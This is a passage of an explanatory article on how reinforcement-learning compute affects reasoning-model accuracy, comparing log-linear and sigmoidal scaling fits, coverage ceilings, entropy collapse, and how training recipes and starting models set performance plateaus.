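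Microsoft limited answers to about 8,000 tokens at the start of training, then repeatedly doubled the limit until it reached 128,000. A later step could therefore use far more compute than an early one, so a line that is straight when plotted against the logarithm of steps would look different when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

The starting model changed too. When a run collapsed or a better pretrained model became available, Microsoft took a model that had not yet been through RL, fine-tuned it on roughly a million successful answers from earlier RL training, and resumed RL from there. Each new pretrained model may have had a higher coverage ceiling, so even if accuracy eventually passed the first model's ceiling, RL would not necessarily be the reason.

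This procedure also produced weak evidence that RL had narrowed the model's range of answers. Once RL resumed, the model performed worse if it had been fine-tuned on answers from only the final checkpoint than if it had been fine-tuned on answers from several strong checkpoints. Microsoft suggests that answers from several checkpoints may have been more diverse, which would have helped the model explore.

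Microsoft's method of selecting training problems may be better evidence about reweighting than the curves are. In its usual settings, the model first answers each problem 16 times, and the system discards the problem unless between 5% and 80% of the answers earn a reward. The model then generates a group of 128 answers to each remaining problem, and the system keeps the problem only if between 10% and 80% of them succeed, so at least 13 must be right.

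A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts has almost no chance of passing that filter, so RL could not have sustained the climb by directly amplifying such rare successes. Practice on easier problems had to make harder ones solvable fairly often before they could contribute. That could happen because the problems share strategies or steps that the model already has, or because the model is learning new ones. Microsoft reports some transfer between domains. Including science and math problems in training improved performance on multi-step software engineering and tool use, but training on those tasks had no clear effect on science and math.

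### Why product generations don't form one curve

Companies usually change several things between product generations, including RL compute, so adding the scores of successive products to these curves may not show the effect of RL compute alone.

Newer products often start from a different pretrained model. Meta rebuilt its pretraining process for Muse Spark and estimates that it can reach the same capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute that its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, needed. Cursor tested how much earlier training matters by giving a smaller model three different amounts of additional pretraining on code, followed by the same RL run. The versions that predicted text better after a short fine-tuning also earned more reward after a fixed number of RL steps. A newer product can therefore score higher after RL even if the company uses no more RL compute than before.

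Training data and methods change as well. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2 and added text feedback to the rewards, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Fine-tuning on another model's answers can also replace much of the RL. Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning examples from OpenAI's o3-mini before applying RL. Epoch AI estimates that the RL used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining, yet the model had impressive benchmark scores.

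The effect of thinking longer at test time is harder to separate from the effect of RL training, because RL itself teaches models to use longer answers. Ord compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. The reasoning model was only somewhat better with the same number of tokens. Most of its advantage came from making good use of about 30 times as many.

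Longer answers also complicate comparisons with a coverage ceiling. One 30,000-token answer contains as many tokens as thirty 1,000-token answers, and the model may try several approaches within it. A higher pass@1 could therefore partly reflect search that used to require separate attempts. However, the model has to decide for itself which approach worked, whereas pass@k relies on an outside checker to recognize a success.

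### How much thinking is extra training worth?

Ord uses the OpenAI charts to estimate how gains from RL compute compare with gains from thinking at test time. In the o1 chart, 100 times as much thinking raises AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. RL compute adds only about 16 points per tenfold increase, and the o3 chart shows a similar slope. RL compute must therefore grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude to produce the same improvement. By this estimate, 10 times as much RL compute helps about as much as 3 times as much thinking, and 10,000 times as much RL compute helps about as much as 100 times as much thinking.

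A comparison between o1 and o3 supports the estimate. OpenAI trained o3 with about 10 times as much compute as o1, and Ord finds that o3 needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's performance. GPT-5 shows a similar advantage over o3 on two other benchmarks. That would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had used another 10 times as much RL compute, but Ord infers that increase from the pattern itself, so the GPT-5 comparison adds little independent support.

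Companies could scale up RL cheaply at first because they started with so little of it. If RL compute grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total training cost rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ended.

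Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement between successive GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. This estimate is much less certain, because it combines the exchange rate above with other researchers' estimates that 100 times as much pretraining improves a model about as much as 1,000 times as much thinking. It also extends a slope measured on one company's models and one math exam to general ability, and to a larger range of compute than either chart covers.

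Critics reply that extra thinking can't always substitute for extra training, because more thinking eventually stops helping and RL may raise the level at which that happens. Ord's exchange rate comes mostly from the middle of the accuracy range, so it can't show whether RL raises that level. Ord agrees that RL helps models use longer reasoning productively, but he is concerned that companies then have to pay for that reasoning every time someone uses the model.

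The RL slope may also depend on choices that companies can change. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If accuracy is log-linear in steps, its slope against compute will then be half its slope against steps. Keeping answers shorter could steepen the slope against compute, as long as it didn't reduce accuracy. More varied training problems might help too, particularly if companies have so far increased compute faster than they have added good problems.

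### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis means

A log-linear curve has the form

score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where C is compute and b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. The gain from one more GPU-hour is b/(C × ln 10), which shrinks in proportion to the compute already spent. With b = 16, close to the slope in OpenAI's charts, each additional point requires about 15% more compute. That is roughly 150 GPU-hours for a run that has used 1,000, and 15,000 for a run that has used 100,000.

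Progress can therefore slow over time even if the curve against compute stays straight. OpenAI increased training compute about tenfold from o1 to o3, which came out four months later. Epoch AI expects that once RL runs are as large as the biggest training runs overall, growth in RL compute will slow to about fourfold a year. A tenfold increase would then take about 20 months, so the same 16-point gain would take five times as long. A company's scores could level off because of its budget, even if its models haven't reached a limit on what they can learn.

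The line in the o3 chart would also have to flatten soon, because at its average slope another tenfold increase in compute would raise accuracy from 88% to more than 100%. Developers can move to harder tests, but the new curve will measure performance on different problems.

A line that looks straight so far may also be about to flatten. Cheng and colleagues fitted log-linear and log-sigmoid curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to almost twice the compute. The model trained only on math stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, but the one trained on math and code began to level off, and the log-sigmoid curve predicted its average score better.

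Even a line that stayed straight for much longer would fit either view of RL. Reweighting alone can produce such a line if the problems vary widely in difficulty, and training that adds abilities could produce it if each new ability took several times as much compute as the one before.

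## What does the sigmoidal compute law say, and can its predicted plateau be trusted?

Khatri and colleagues state their units of compute and give an equation for where the curve is heading. Most company charts leave out the units, and none includes such an equation. The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, about a quarter of them in a single run. Khatri and colleagues used the first half of that run to forecast the second.

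### The equation

The law relates the score R to the RL compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the fitted asymptote, so A − R₀ is the total gain that unlimited compute would bring. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of that gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

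The equation is easier to read in terms of the share of the total gain achieved so far, f. Rearranging gives

f/(1 − f) = (C/C_mid)^B

so every doubling of compute multiplies the odds f/(1 − f) by 2^B. With B = 1.70, the factor is about 3.2. Starting from the midpoint, three successive doublings take the share from 50% to 76%, then 91%, then 97%.

This form makes the strong assumption that a run that takes off quickly must also level off quickly. The same B controls both, so the curve is symmetrical around C_mid on a logarithmic axis. The reweighting calculations don't require this symmetry. In those calculations, the late part of the curve depended on how many very hard problems remained, which the early scores may not reveal. Cheng and colleagues derive the sigmoid in their theorems only as an approximation over a limited stretch of training.

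### How Khatri and colleagues fitted it

The 8-billion-parameter starting model had already been fine-tuned on about 32 billion tokens of reasoning traces, counting repeats. It could therefore write long solutions before RL began, and the curve measures only what RL added.

For the RL stage, the researchers made repeated passes through Polaris-53K, a public collection of about 53,000 math problems. They chose the 1,000 held-out problems at random from the same collection, so the fitted plateau applies to problems of that kind. In each test, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times, and the average over all 16,000 answers became one point on the curve. Random variation in the answers adds a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points to each average.

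The fits usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the data in most of the smaller experiments. Accuracy rises quickly and almost linearly in that period, and less stable set-ups often stall early or deviate from the trend.

Fitting A, B and C_mid all at once was difficult, so the researchers searched a grid. They tried values of A from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, combined each with 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours, found the best B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. This search can't return a plateau above 0.80, even for a run that shows no sign of leveling off. The limit didn't affect the main run, whose best value of A was well inside the grid.

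### The 100,000 GPU-hour run

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the scores from their main run of 7,400 steps between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. They then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the new scores closely followed the extended curve.

Putting those values into the equation gives the following progress. The published table of fitted values doesn't include the starting score, R₀, so the last column assumes 30% for illustration.

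| GPU-hours | Share of total gain | Accuracy if the curve starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 37.2% |
| 10,909 | 50% | 47.3% |
| 25,000 | 80% | 57.7% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 63.7% |
| 200,000 | 99.3% | 64.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 64.5% |

On the fitted curve, the second half of the run added less than 5% of the total gain. The total gain can't exceed 64.5 percentage points, whatever the starting score was, so the last 50,000 GPU-hours added at most about 3 points. If the starting score was 30%, they added 1.6 points.

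A model can therefore still be improving after 7,000 steps and be very close to its fitted plateau. The later steps of this run contributed little, which weakens its length as evidence against a ceiling. Whether the model had gained nearly all it could from RL depends on whether 0.645 is a real limit.

### Sigmoid against power law

Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law, which in this setting would be

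R = A − D/C^B

where D is a constant. It also has an asymptote, but no slow start. Khatri and colleagues fitted both forms to the main run over several ranges of compute.

| Range fitted (GPU-hours) | Sigmoid's A | Power law's A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50,000 | 0.645 | – |
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 0.74 |
| 30,000 to 60,000 | – | Agrees with the sigmoid |
| 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 | – |

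The researchers call the power law's predicted plateau of 1.0 clearly incorrect because the actual curve levels off near 0.65. They prefer the sigmoid for this reason and because a power law fits only above some minimum compute. Discarding the points below that minimum weakens a fit based on only about 75 points.

The power law estimates A poorly because it is the wrong shape for the early data. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, it can only bend downwards, whereas the fitted sigmoid bends upwards until about 10,900 GPU-hours. To follow that stretch, the power law has to stay nearly straight, which gives it a very high asymptote. We can therefore infer little from this failure about what would happen after 100,000 GPU-hours.

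When C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid is approximately a power law with the same A. This makes the fit from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours the best evidence for the plateau, since a power law gives about the same plateau without tying how the curve levels off to how it takes off.

In their conference slides, Khatri and colleagues note that the curve is bounded because the accuracy metric is, but the metric's limit of 100% doesn't explain a plateau at 64.5%. The sigmoid also has a plateau whatever its parameters. If scores rose in a straight line, the fit would produce a high A and a midpoint far beyond the data.

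Khatri and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment three times and found that A varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they adopt an error margin of 0.02 for the value 0.645. That margin accounts for random variation between runs, but not for the possibility that the sigmoid is the wrong curve.

### How much of the climb was left to forecast

How strongly a successful extrapolation supports the plateau depends on how far up the curve the forecast began. We can calculate that starting point from the fitted parameters for three sets of runs. Scout, a Llama 4 model from Meta, is larger than the main run's model but activates only part of its network for each token.

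| Run | Compute used for the fit | Compute at the end | Share of gain when the fit ended | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main 8B run | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |
| Smaller 8B runs | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |

In each case, the curve had already completed at least nine-tenths of its predicted rise. These tests show that the last part of the rise is predictable, but they are much weaker evidence that the plateau can be predicted from only the first half.

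They are also a weak test of the plateau itself. The main run's fitted curve is still rising at 50,000 GPU-hours. If accuracy had continued in a straight line at that slope against the logarithm of compute, the next doubling would have brought 7.7% of the total gain instead of 4.7%. The difference is at most 1.9 percentage points, or 1 point if the starting score was 30%. With more than 30 evaluations in the second half, a gap of that size should be visible, so the data favour a curve that is bending, but they are weaker evidence of where it levels off.

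Suppose again that the starting score was 30%. The fitted sigmoid passes through 62.1% at 50,000 GPU-hours and 63.7% at 100,000, and flattens at 64.5%. A power law can pass through the same two scores but flatten at 71.4%. Between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, the two curves differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points, less than the sampling noise in one evaluation. Even at a million GPU-hours, they would be 3 percentage points apart.

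This alternative fits the earlier scores badly. Extended back to 30,000 GPU-hours, it runs 1.4 points above the sigmoid. The case for 64.5% over 71.4% therefore depends on one smooth process governing training from 30,000 GPU-hours onwards. That is a reasonable default assumption, but under the reweighting account, accuracy could also level off as the easier problems run out, then rise again when rare strategies become common.

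The law also applies only to stable training, because its equation can describe a curve that rises and flattens but not one that falls. Khatri and colleagues' version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as too many answers hit the length limit.

### What other groups found when they fitted it

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) fitted the same equation to a different kind of score, the cumulative solve rate. This is the share of theorems that the model has proved at least once so far, so it can never fall. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The model attempted every theorem eight times in each round.

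To check the fits, they removed the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, and separately dropped half the points at random. The asymptote varied by 1.1%, so they treat smaller differences between methods with caution. This is good evidence that a few points don't determine the result, but it can't show that the sigmoidal form is right, because every refit uses it. Bailey and colleagues say true asymptotes can't be observed, and they use fitted ones to supplement long runs, not to replace them. They also developed a method in which the model writes practice problems for itself as well. Starting from the same model as their best ordinary RL run, this method surpassed the asymptote they had fitted to that run. That asymptote was therefore not a limit on what training could get out of the starting model.

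*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats the fitted value as a stronger kind of limit. It applies the sigmoid to RL after fine-tuning and defines the ceiling, A, as the "theoretical upper bound of performance" with infinite RL compute. A is that bound within the equation, but the equation can't show whether a real model would stop improving there.

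Some runs are too short to reveal a plateau, even at thousands of steps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* trains small models on chess games and then uses RL to train them on chess puzzles, for 1,000 to 5,000 steps per run. Of the four model sizes given RL, only the smallest, with 20 million parameters, got far enough into the flat part of the curve for a usable estimate of A. The larger models would have needed roughly ten times as much RL compute per run. The researchers warn against taking the log-linear curves they fitted to those models as evidence of unbounded improvement.

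*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses a different equation, a power law for the loss on test problems, and also reports that early training can predict the rest of a run. Under a pure power law, the loss keeps falling towards zero, so performance has no plateau short of perfect. If two equations with such different limits can both forecast the next stretch of training, we can't tell from their forecasts which limit is right.

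### Extending two runs past the fitted range

Cheng and colleagues compared the saturating and non-saturating forms directly on two runs, which they fitted up to step 200 and continued to step 350. Both runs began from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model that the researchers had not fine-tuned. The first run trained on math problems, and the second added 5,000 coding problems. Cheng and colleagues fitted their curves to results on outside benchmarks, including coding and planning tasks, whereas Khatri and colleagues used only held-out problems from the training collection.

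Up to step 200, both forms had an average R² (the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for) above 0.99. R² was lower for individual benchmarks, between about 0.85 and 0.99. Averaging across benchmarks smooths out much of the noise, so the high average doesn't mean that each benchmark's scores closely followed a curve.

After step 200, only the math run stayed close to the log-linear prediction. The log-sigmoid curve tracked the math-and-code run better on average and on MATH500 (high-school competition problems), AIME and ACPBench (a planning test). Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for math.

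The two runs shared a starting model and most of their training data, yet different curves fitted them best. The first 200 steps alone gave no basis for choosing between the curves. The math run's straight line isn't evidence against a plateau, because it might have bent with more training.

The fitted asymptotes were often unstable. For the math run on MATH500, the asymptote A reached 1.0, the highest value Cheng and colleagues allowed. A also reached 1.0 on LiveCodeBench, where the fitted midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours, although the data covered only a few thousand. The equation produces fits like these when the data contain no visible plateau.

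The predicted ceiling, A, also depended on the unit of compute. For the math-and-code run on LiveCodeBench, fitting the same scores gave an A of 0.485 with compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute in training steps. If the logarithm of GPU-hours had been an exactly linear function of the logarithm of steps, changing the unit would have changed B and C_mid but not A. The relation in these runs was nearly linear, and the small departure from linearity moved A by more than 10 percentage points.

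Khatri and colleagues' main fit is much better determined than these because it has far more evaluation points, uses a larger set of problems drawn from the training collection, and extends well into the flat part of the curve. The contrast suggests that a fitted asymptote deserves very little trust when the plateau lies outside the data, but some trust once the run has passed through most of the bend.

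### Comparing the plateau with coverage

Even a well-determined plateau doesn't show what caused it. Comparing the plateau with the coverage ceiling requires the starting model's pass@k on the same problems, which Khatri and colleagues don't report. They give only the average score over 16 answers, which estimates pass@1.

The missing measurement, sampling the starting model 256 times on each of the 1,000 held-out problems, would have required 256,000 answers, less than 2% of the number the model generated during the main run. If the starting model had solved about 65% of the problems within 256 attempts, a plateau at 64.5% would be what the strict reweighting account predicts. If it had solved 90%, something else must have limited the run, such as the training method or the choice of problems. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a commentary on the paper, points out that the experiments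 don't show the effect of different training data. It describes the law as more useful for comparing design choices than for revealing anything fundamental about models.

Cheng and colleagues do report pass@k for their starting model, which allows a comparison. The comparison is rough because they used slightly different sampling settings for pass@k and the learning curves, and each AIME set has only 30 problems. The asymptotes below come from the fits to GPU-hours.

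| Benchmark and training data | Fitted asymptote | Starting pass@1 | Starting pass@16 | Starting pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, math | 36% | 16% | 51% | 90% |
| AIME 2024, math and code | 47% | 16% | 51% | 90% |
| AIME 2025, math | 26% | 12% | 33% | 77% |
| AIME 2025, math and code | 36% | 12% | 33% | 77% |
| MATH500, math | 100% | 73% | 91% | 98% |
| MATH500, math and code | 90% | 73% | 91% | 98% |

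On AIME, the predicted plateaus are far below the coverage ceiling at 1,024 attempts. Guessing inflates that ceiling, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. But 16 random guesses would include it less than 2% of the time, and three of the four predicted plateaus are below even the starting model's pass@16. So if these runs were about to flatten, it was not because they were running out of problems the starting model could solve.

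For the math run on MATH500, by contrast, a real plateau of 100% would breach the ceiling, since the starting model's coverage was 98%. But 100% is only the upper limit of the fit, and the model's measured score at step 200 was 87%. A fitted asymptote can't show that training will exceed a coverage ceiling or that it must stop below one.

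## Is the plateau set by the training recipe or by the starting model?

Cheng and colleagues' AIME scores seemed to be levelling off well below the coverage ceiling, so something else was apparently limiting those runs. To find out what limits a run, researchers can change either the training recipe or the starting model while keeping the other fixed.

### One starting model, several plateaus

Khatri and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter starting model with many variants of their recipe and fitted an asymptote, A, to each run. These changes raised it:

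| Change to the recipe | A before | A after |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the output layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Answer limit raised from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Batch size raised from 512 rollouts to 2,048 | 0.605 | 0.645 |

The precision result is the most informative, because rounding errors have nothing to do with what a model has learned. Large RL systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to update the weights. The two programs round differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Each update uses the ratio of those probabilities to correct for the answers having come from a slightly older copy of the model, and the rounding errors distort that ratio. Calculating the output layer in 32-bit arithmetic in both programs reduces the mismatch.

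This fix doesn't change the starting model's weights and barely changes its pass@k, so a run that levels off at 0.52 because of rounding errors has not reached a limit set by the starting model.

The 0.52 figure is uncertain because the early experiments used only about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, and the unimproved recipe became unstable beyond that. The ±0.02 error margin comes from repeated runs of the final, more stable recipe, so it may be too narrow for this estimate. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value. The 100,000 GPU-hour run began from the same model and reached about 0.64 accuracy on the same held-out problems, so neither 0.52 nor 0.61 was the most that RL could get out of that model.

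The loss function, which turns rewards into weight updates, also affected the plateau. GRPO and a variant called DAPO limit each update by clipping. With GRPO's usual threshold of 0.2, a token in a right answer that starts at 1% probability stops contributing once it reaches 1.2%. CISPO, another loss function, keeps every token in the update and caps its weight instead. Switching from DAPO's loss to CISPO raised A by a large margin in the early experiments. Within DAPO, raising the upper clipping threshold increased A up to a point and then lowered it. Khatri and colleagues found this effect on A striking because most settings of this kind affect only how fast a run converges.

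The result for longer answers is harder to interpret. A higher length limit would also let the starting model write longer answers, which would probably raise its pass@k and therefore the coverage ceiling. The comparison still shows that an early lead can be misleading. If both runs start at 30%, then according to their fitted curves, the run with shorter answers is about 7 points ahead at 16,000 GPU-hours, and the run with longer answers overtakes it only at about 35,000.

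The gains from larger batches and longer answers are also closer to the noise. A varies by up to 0.015 either way between identical runs, so chance alone could produce a gap of 0.03, and the gaps in the table are 0.035 and 0.04. The batch-size effect is more believable because it also appeared on outside benchmarks, where runs with smaller batches stopped improving early even while their accuracy on held-out problems from the training collection was still rising. A flat curve on a benchmark such as AIME therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped learning.

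Changing the number of rollouts per problem made little difference. With 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts, A was 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595. This doesn't test whether rare successes limit training, even though a larger group is more likely to include one. Khatri and colleagues kept the total batch fixed, so more rollouts per visit to a problem meant fewer visits, and each problem received about the same number of rollouts for a given amount of training. A test would have to increase the total number of rollouts, as researchers have done to restart stalled models.

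### When single changes stop mattering

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the plateau, A, stayed within the ±0.02 margin in every run. Going back to lower precision or to DAPO's loss made little difference to the 8B model. The changes mostly affected how quickly the model approached its plateau.

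One explanation is that several choices protect against the same failure. The precision fix gives large gains with GRPO and DAPO because those losses are sensitive to errors in the probability ratios, while CISPO is more robust to them. A recipe that uses both CISPO and the precision fix can therefore drop one without much harm. Khatri and colleagues kept the precision fix for this reason, and it did improve results on the larger Scout model.

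Another explanation is that the combined recipe had come close to a limit set by the model and the data, so no single setting mattered much any more. The seven altered runs fit this explanation, since they all ended near 0.61, but a larger batch then raised A to 0.645 without any change to the model. A plateau that stays about the same through many recipe changes can therefore still shift with a different one.

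These experiments can therefore show that a particular plateau is below the starting model's limit, but not that the model has no limit. Every value of A that Khatri and colleagues found for the 8B model could be below its coverage ceiling.

### Running out of useful answers

A run can also flatten because fewer of its rollouts provide a training signal. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all 16 of its answers will be right on 19% of visits, and those visits provide no signal. At a success rate of 99%, this happens on 85% of visits. At 1%, all 16 answers are wrong equally often, which also provides no signal. As accuracy rises, more of each batch is spent on problems the model has already mastered, while the hardest ones still contribute almost nothing.

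Khatri and colleagues got a higher asymptote when they left the uninformative groups out of the batch average, and also when they permanently dropped any problem once the model had solved it at least 90% of the time. Part of the earlier flattening was therefore due to how the recipe handled easy problems. Neither change creates any signal on problems the model never solves, so a run can still stall when its training set has too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

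Runs can also fail in a different way when too many answers hit the length limit. With batches of 768, runs in which 10% to 15% of answers were cut off usually lost accuracy and didn't recover without intervention. Cut-off answers shrink the useful part of the batch, which could explain the loss, but rambling answers could also be a symptom of a run that was already going wrong. ScaleRL interrupts overlong reasoning and prompts the model to give a final answer. On the 8B model, this recipe kept the share of cut-off answers below 5% for more than 90% of training. On Scout, the share stayed below 2% throughout, perhaps because larger models control their length better and follow the interruption more reliably.

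Repeating the same problems may also contribute to the plateau. Khatri and colleagues' main run generated about 15 million rollouts, enough to visit each problem roughly 18 times, and hard problems more often because the recipe drops easy ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues tested repetition directly in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They kept the total amount of training fixed and trained 7-billion-parameter models on smaller and smaller sets of problems, repeated up to 100 times. Up to 25 repetitions didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, but at 100 the model clearly overfitted.

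Eighteen visits fall within the safe range, so repetition probably doesn't explain the plateau in the main run. But this evidence is indirect, because Tan and colleagues' runs lasted only about 100 steps. A model that gains nothing from fresh problems in that time might still need them after several thousand steps.

### Does the model run out of entropy?

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens, and it usually falls during RL. A model with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, so it has little chance of finding a better one to learn from. Training can then stall far below the coverage ceiling. The model may still give some probability to solutions that the starting model occasionally produced, but it produces them too rarely for training to amplify them.

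Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, propose a law that links entropy, H, to the score on test problems, R:

R = −a × e^H + b

The constants a and b come from fitting the law to the training run. As the entropy H falls to zero, e^H falls to 1 and the score rises to b − a, the law's predicted ceiling. Cui and colleagues conclude that models gain performance by losing entropy, and stop improving when no entropy is left.

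The experiments covered eleven open models from four families, using three RL algorithms and no KL penalty. According to Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025), entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models made 76% of their eventual gains in the same period. These figures fit the law well. Under its equation, a model that starts with an entropy of 0.4 should make 77% of the available improvement by the time it has lost 73% of that entropy.

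Cui and colleagues also derive why entropy falls. It falls when a token's probability and the change in its raw score have a positive covariance, meaning that training tends to raise the scores of tokens that were already likely. The covariance was positive for most of training because the model's confident choices tended to earn rewards. This is reweighting at the level of tokens, and it can use up the variety that further reweighting depends on.

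But the ceiling b − a depends on the recipe. The law describes runs in which nobody intervened to preserve entropy, and Cui and colleagues developed two methods that do so by limiting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training software verl, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% across benchmarks with the better method, compared with 45.8% with GRPO. On AIME 2024, it scored 36.8%, compared with 21.8%. Both runs began from the same model, so the plateau under ordinary GRPO was not the model's limit.

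The close fit doesn't show that lost entropy causes the plateau. Accuracy rises and entropy falls throughout these runs, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither directly affected the other. In runs by Khatri and colleagues, entropy alone didn't determine how well the model did. Batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 gave nearly identical entropy at each step, but the larger batch gave much better results on outside benchmarks throughout. However, the larger batch used 2.7 times as many rollouts per step, and the law could still hold for each run with its own values of a and b.

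*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the correlation between the two depends heavily on the task. The correlation can also depend on which kind of entropy is measured. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues tracked a chess model during RL. The entropy of its choice of move fell from 1.37 to 0.71, while the entropy of the tokens in its reasoning fell only from 0.54 to 0.49. A model's answers can therefore become much less varied while its reasoning stays almost as varied as before.

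### Larger starting models

Changing the starting model changes the plateau substantially, so the recipe is not the only thing that sets it. When Khatri and colleagues applied ScaleRL to Scout instead of the 8B model, A rose from 0.610 to 0.710, and Scout surpassed the 8B model's performance with one-sixth of the RL compute. The difference in A is about the same size as the one from the precision fix.

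This comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because Scout also has a different architecture. Scout may also have started with a higher score, in which case part of its advantage existed before RL.

Tan and colleagues' study is better controlled, since all seven of its main models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, belong to the Qwen2.5 family and share an architecture. The researchers used the same GRPO settings throughout and repeated each configuration three times. They describe the results with a power law for the error rate L, the share of single attempts that fail:

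log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

Here C is RL compute, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the level of each model's curve. The learning efficiency k(N) controls how fast errors fall, and it depends on model size:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

For the pretrained models without further fine-tuning, one fit gives K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. The table shows what those values mean in practice and the measured accuracy after RL.

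| Model size | Learning efficiency k | Fall in errors from 10 times the RL compute | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 6% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 29% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 51% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 56% |
| Unlimited | 0.135 | 27% | – |

Larger models gain more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, but the advantage of size levels off. This limit, K_max, is not a capability ceiling, because it restricts how fast errors fall as compute grows, not how far they can fall. Its value is uncertain because only one model was larger than 32 billion parameters. When Tan and colleagues left that model out of the fit and used it to test the prediction, they estimated K_max at 0.152.

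The paper's appendix fits the same learning curves with a second equation, in which each model's error rate approaches a floor that depends on the model's size. This equation also predicted the rest of training closely when fitted to the first 30%, so these short runs can't show whether such a floor exists. Several parts of the second equation remain underdetermined, according to the appendix.

The starting model's family matters as well as its size. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models, and the 70-billion-parameter version peaked at about 50% accuracy, compared with about 59% for the fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They suggest that the optimization process governs how RL scales, since the same equation fits both families. But the fitted K_max was 0.089 for Llama and 0.128 for the comparable Qwen models, so differences between the two families before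 RL also affected how much they gained from it.

### More pretraining

In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues varied pretraining while keeping almost everything else the same. They took 36 starting models that differed in size and amount of pretraining, fine-tuned each on sample lines of play, and then ran RL on the puzzles.

A model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts moves in unseen human games, strongly predicted its puzzle score after RL. The rank correlation between the two was −0.93 at low RL compute and −0.99 at the highest level examined. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues combined these relationships into a formula and tested it on runs left out of the fit, where its typical error was about 2 percentage points. The error rose to almost 5 points when they left out all the runs of the largest size.

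The clearest evidence about plateaus comes from ten of the smallest models, each with 20 million parameters. They had the same architecture, fine-tuning and RL recipe, and differed only in how much pretraining they had received. Their fitted plateaus ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. So an RL plateau can depend strongly on the starting model even when the recipe is the same.

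Early in this range, extra pretraining helped more than extra RL. As the total budget grew, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. The results were different with repeated sampling. Pass@16 rose during RL in the smallest model, but in the larger ones it stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and further pretraining often raised it more than the same amount of RL compute.

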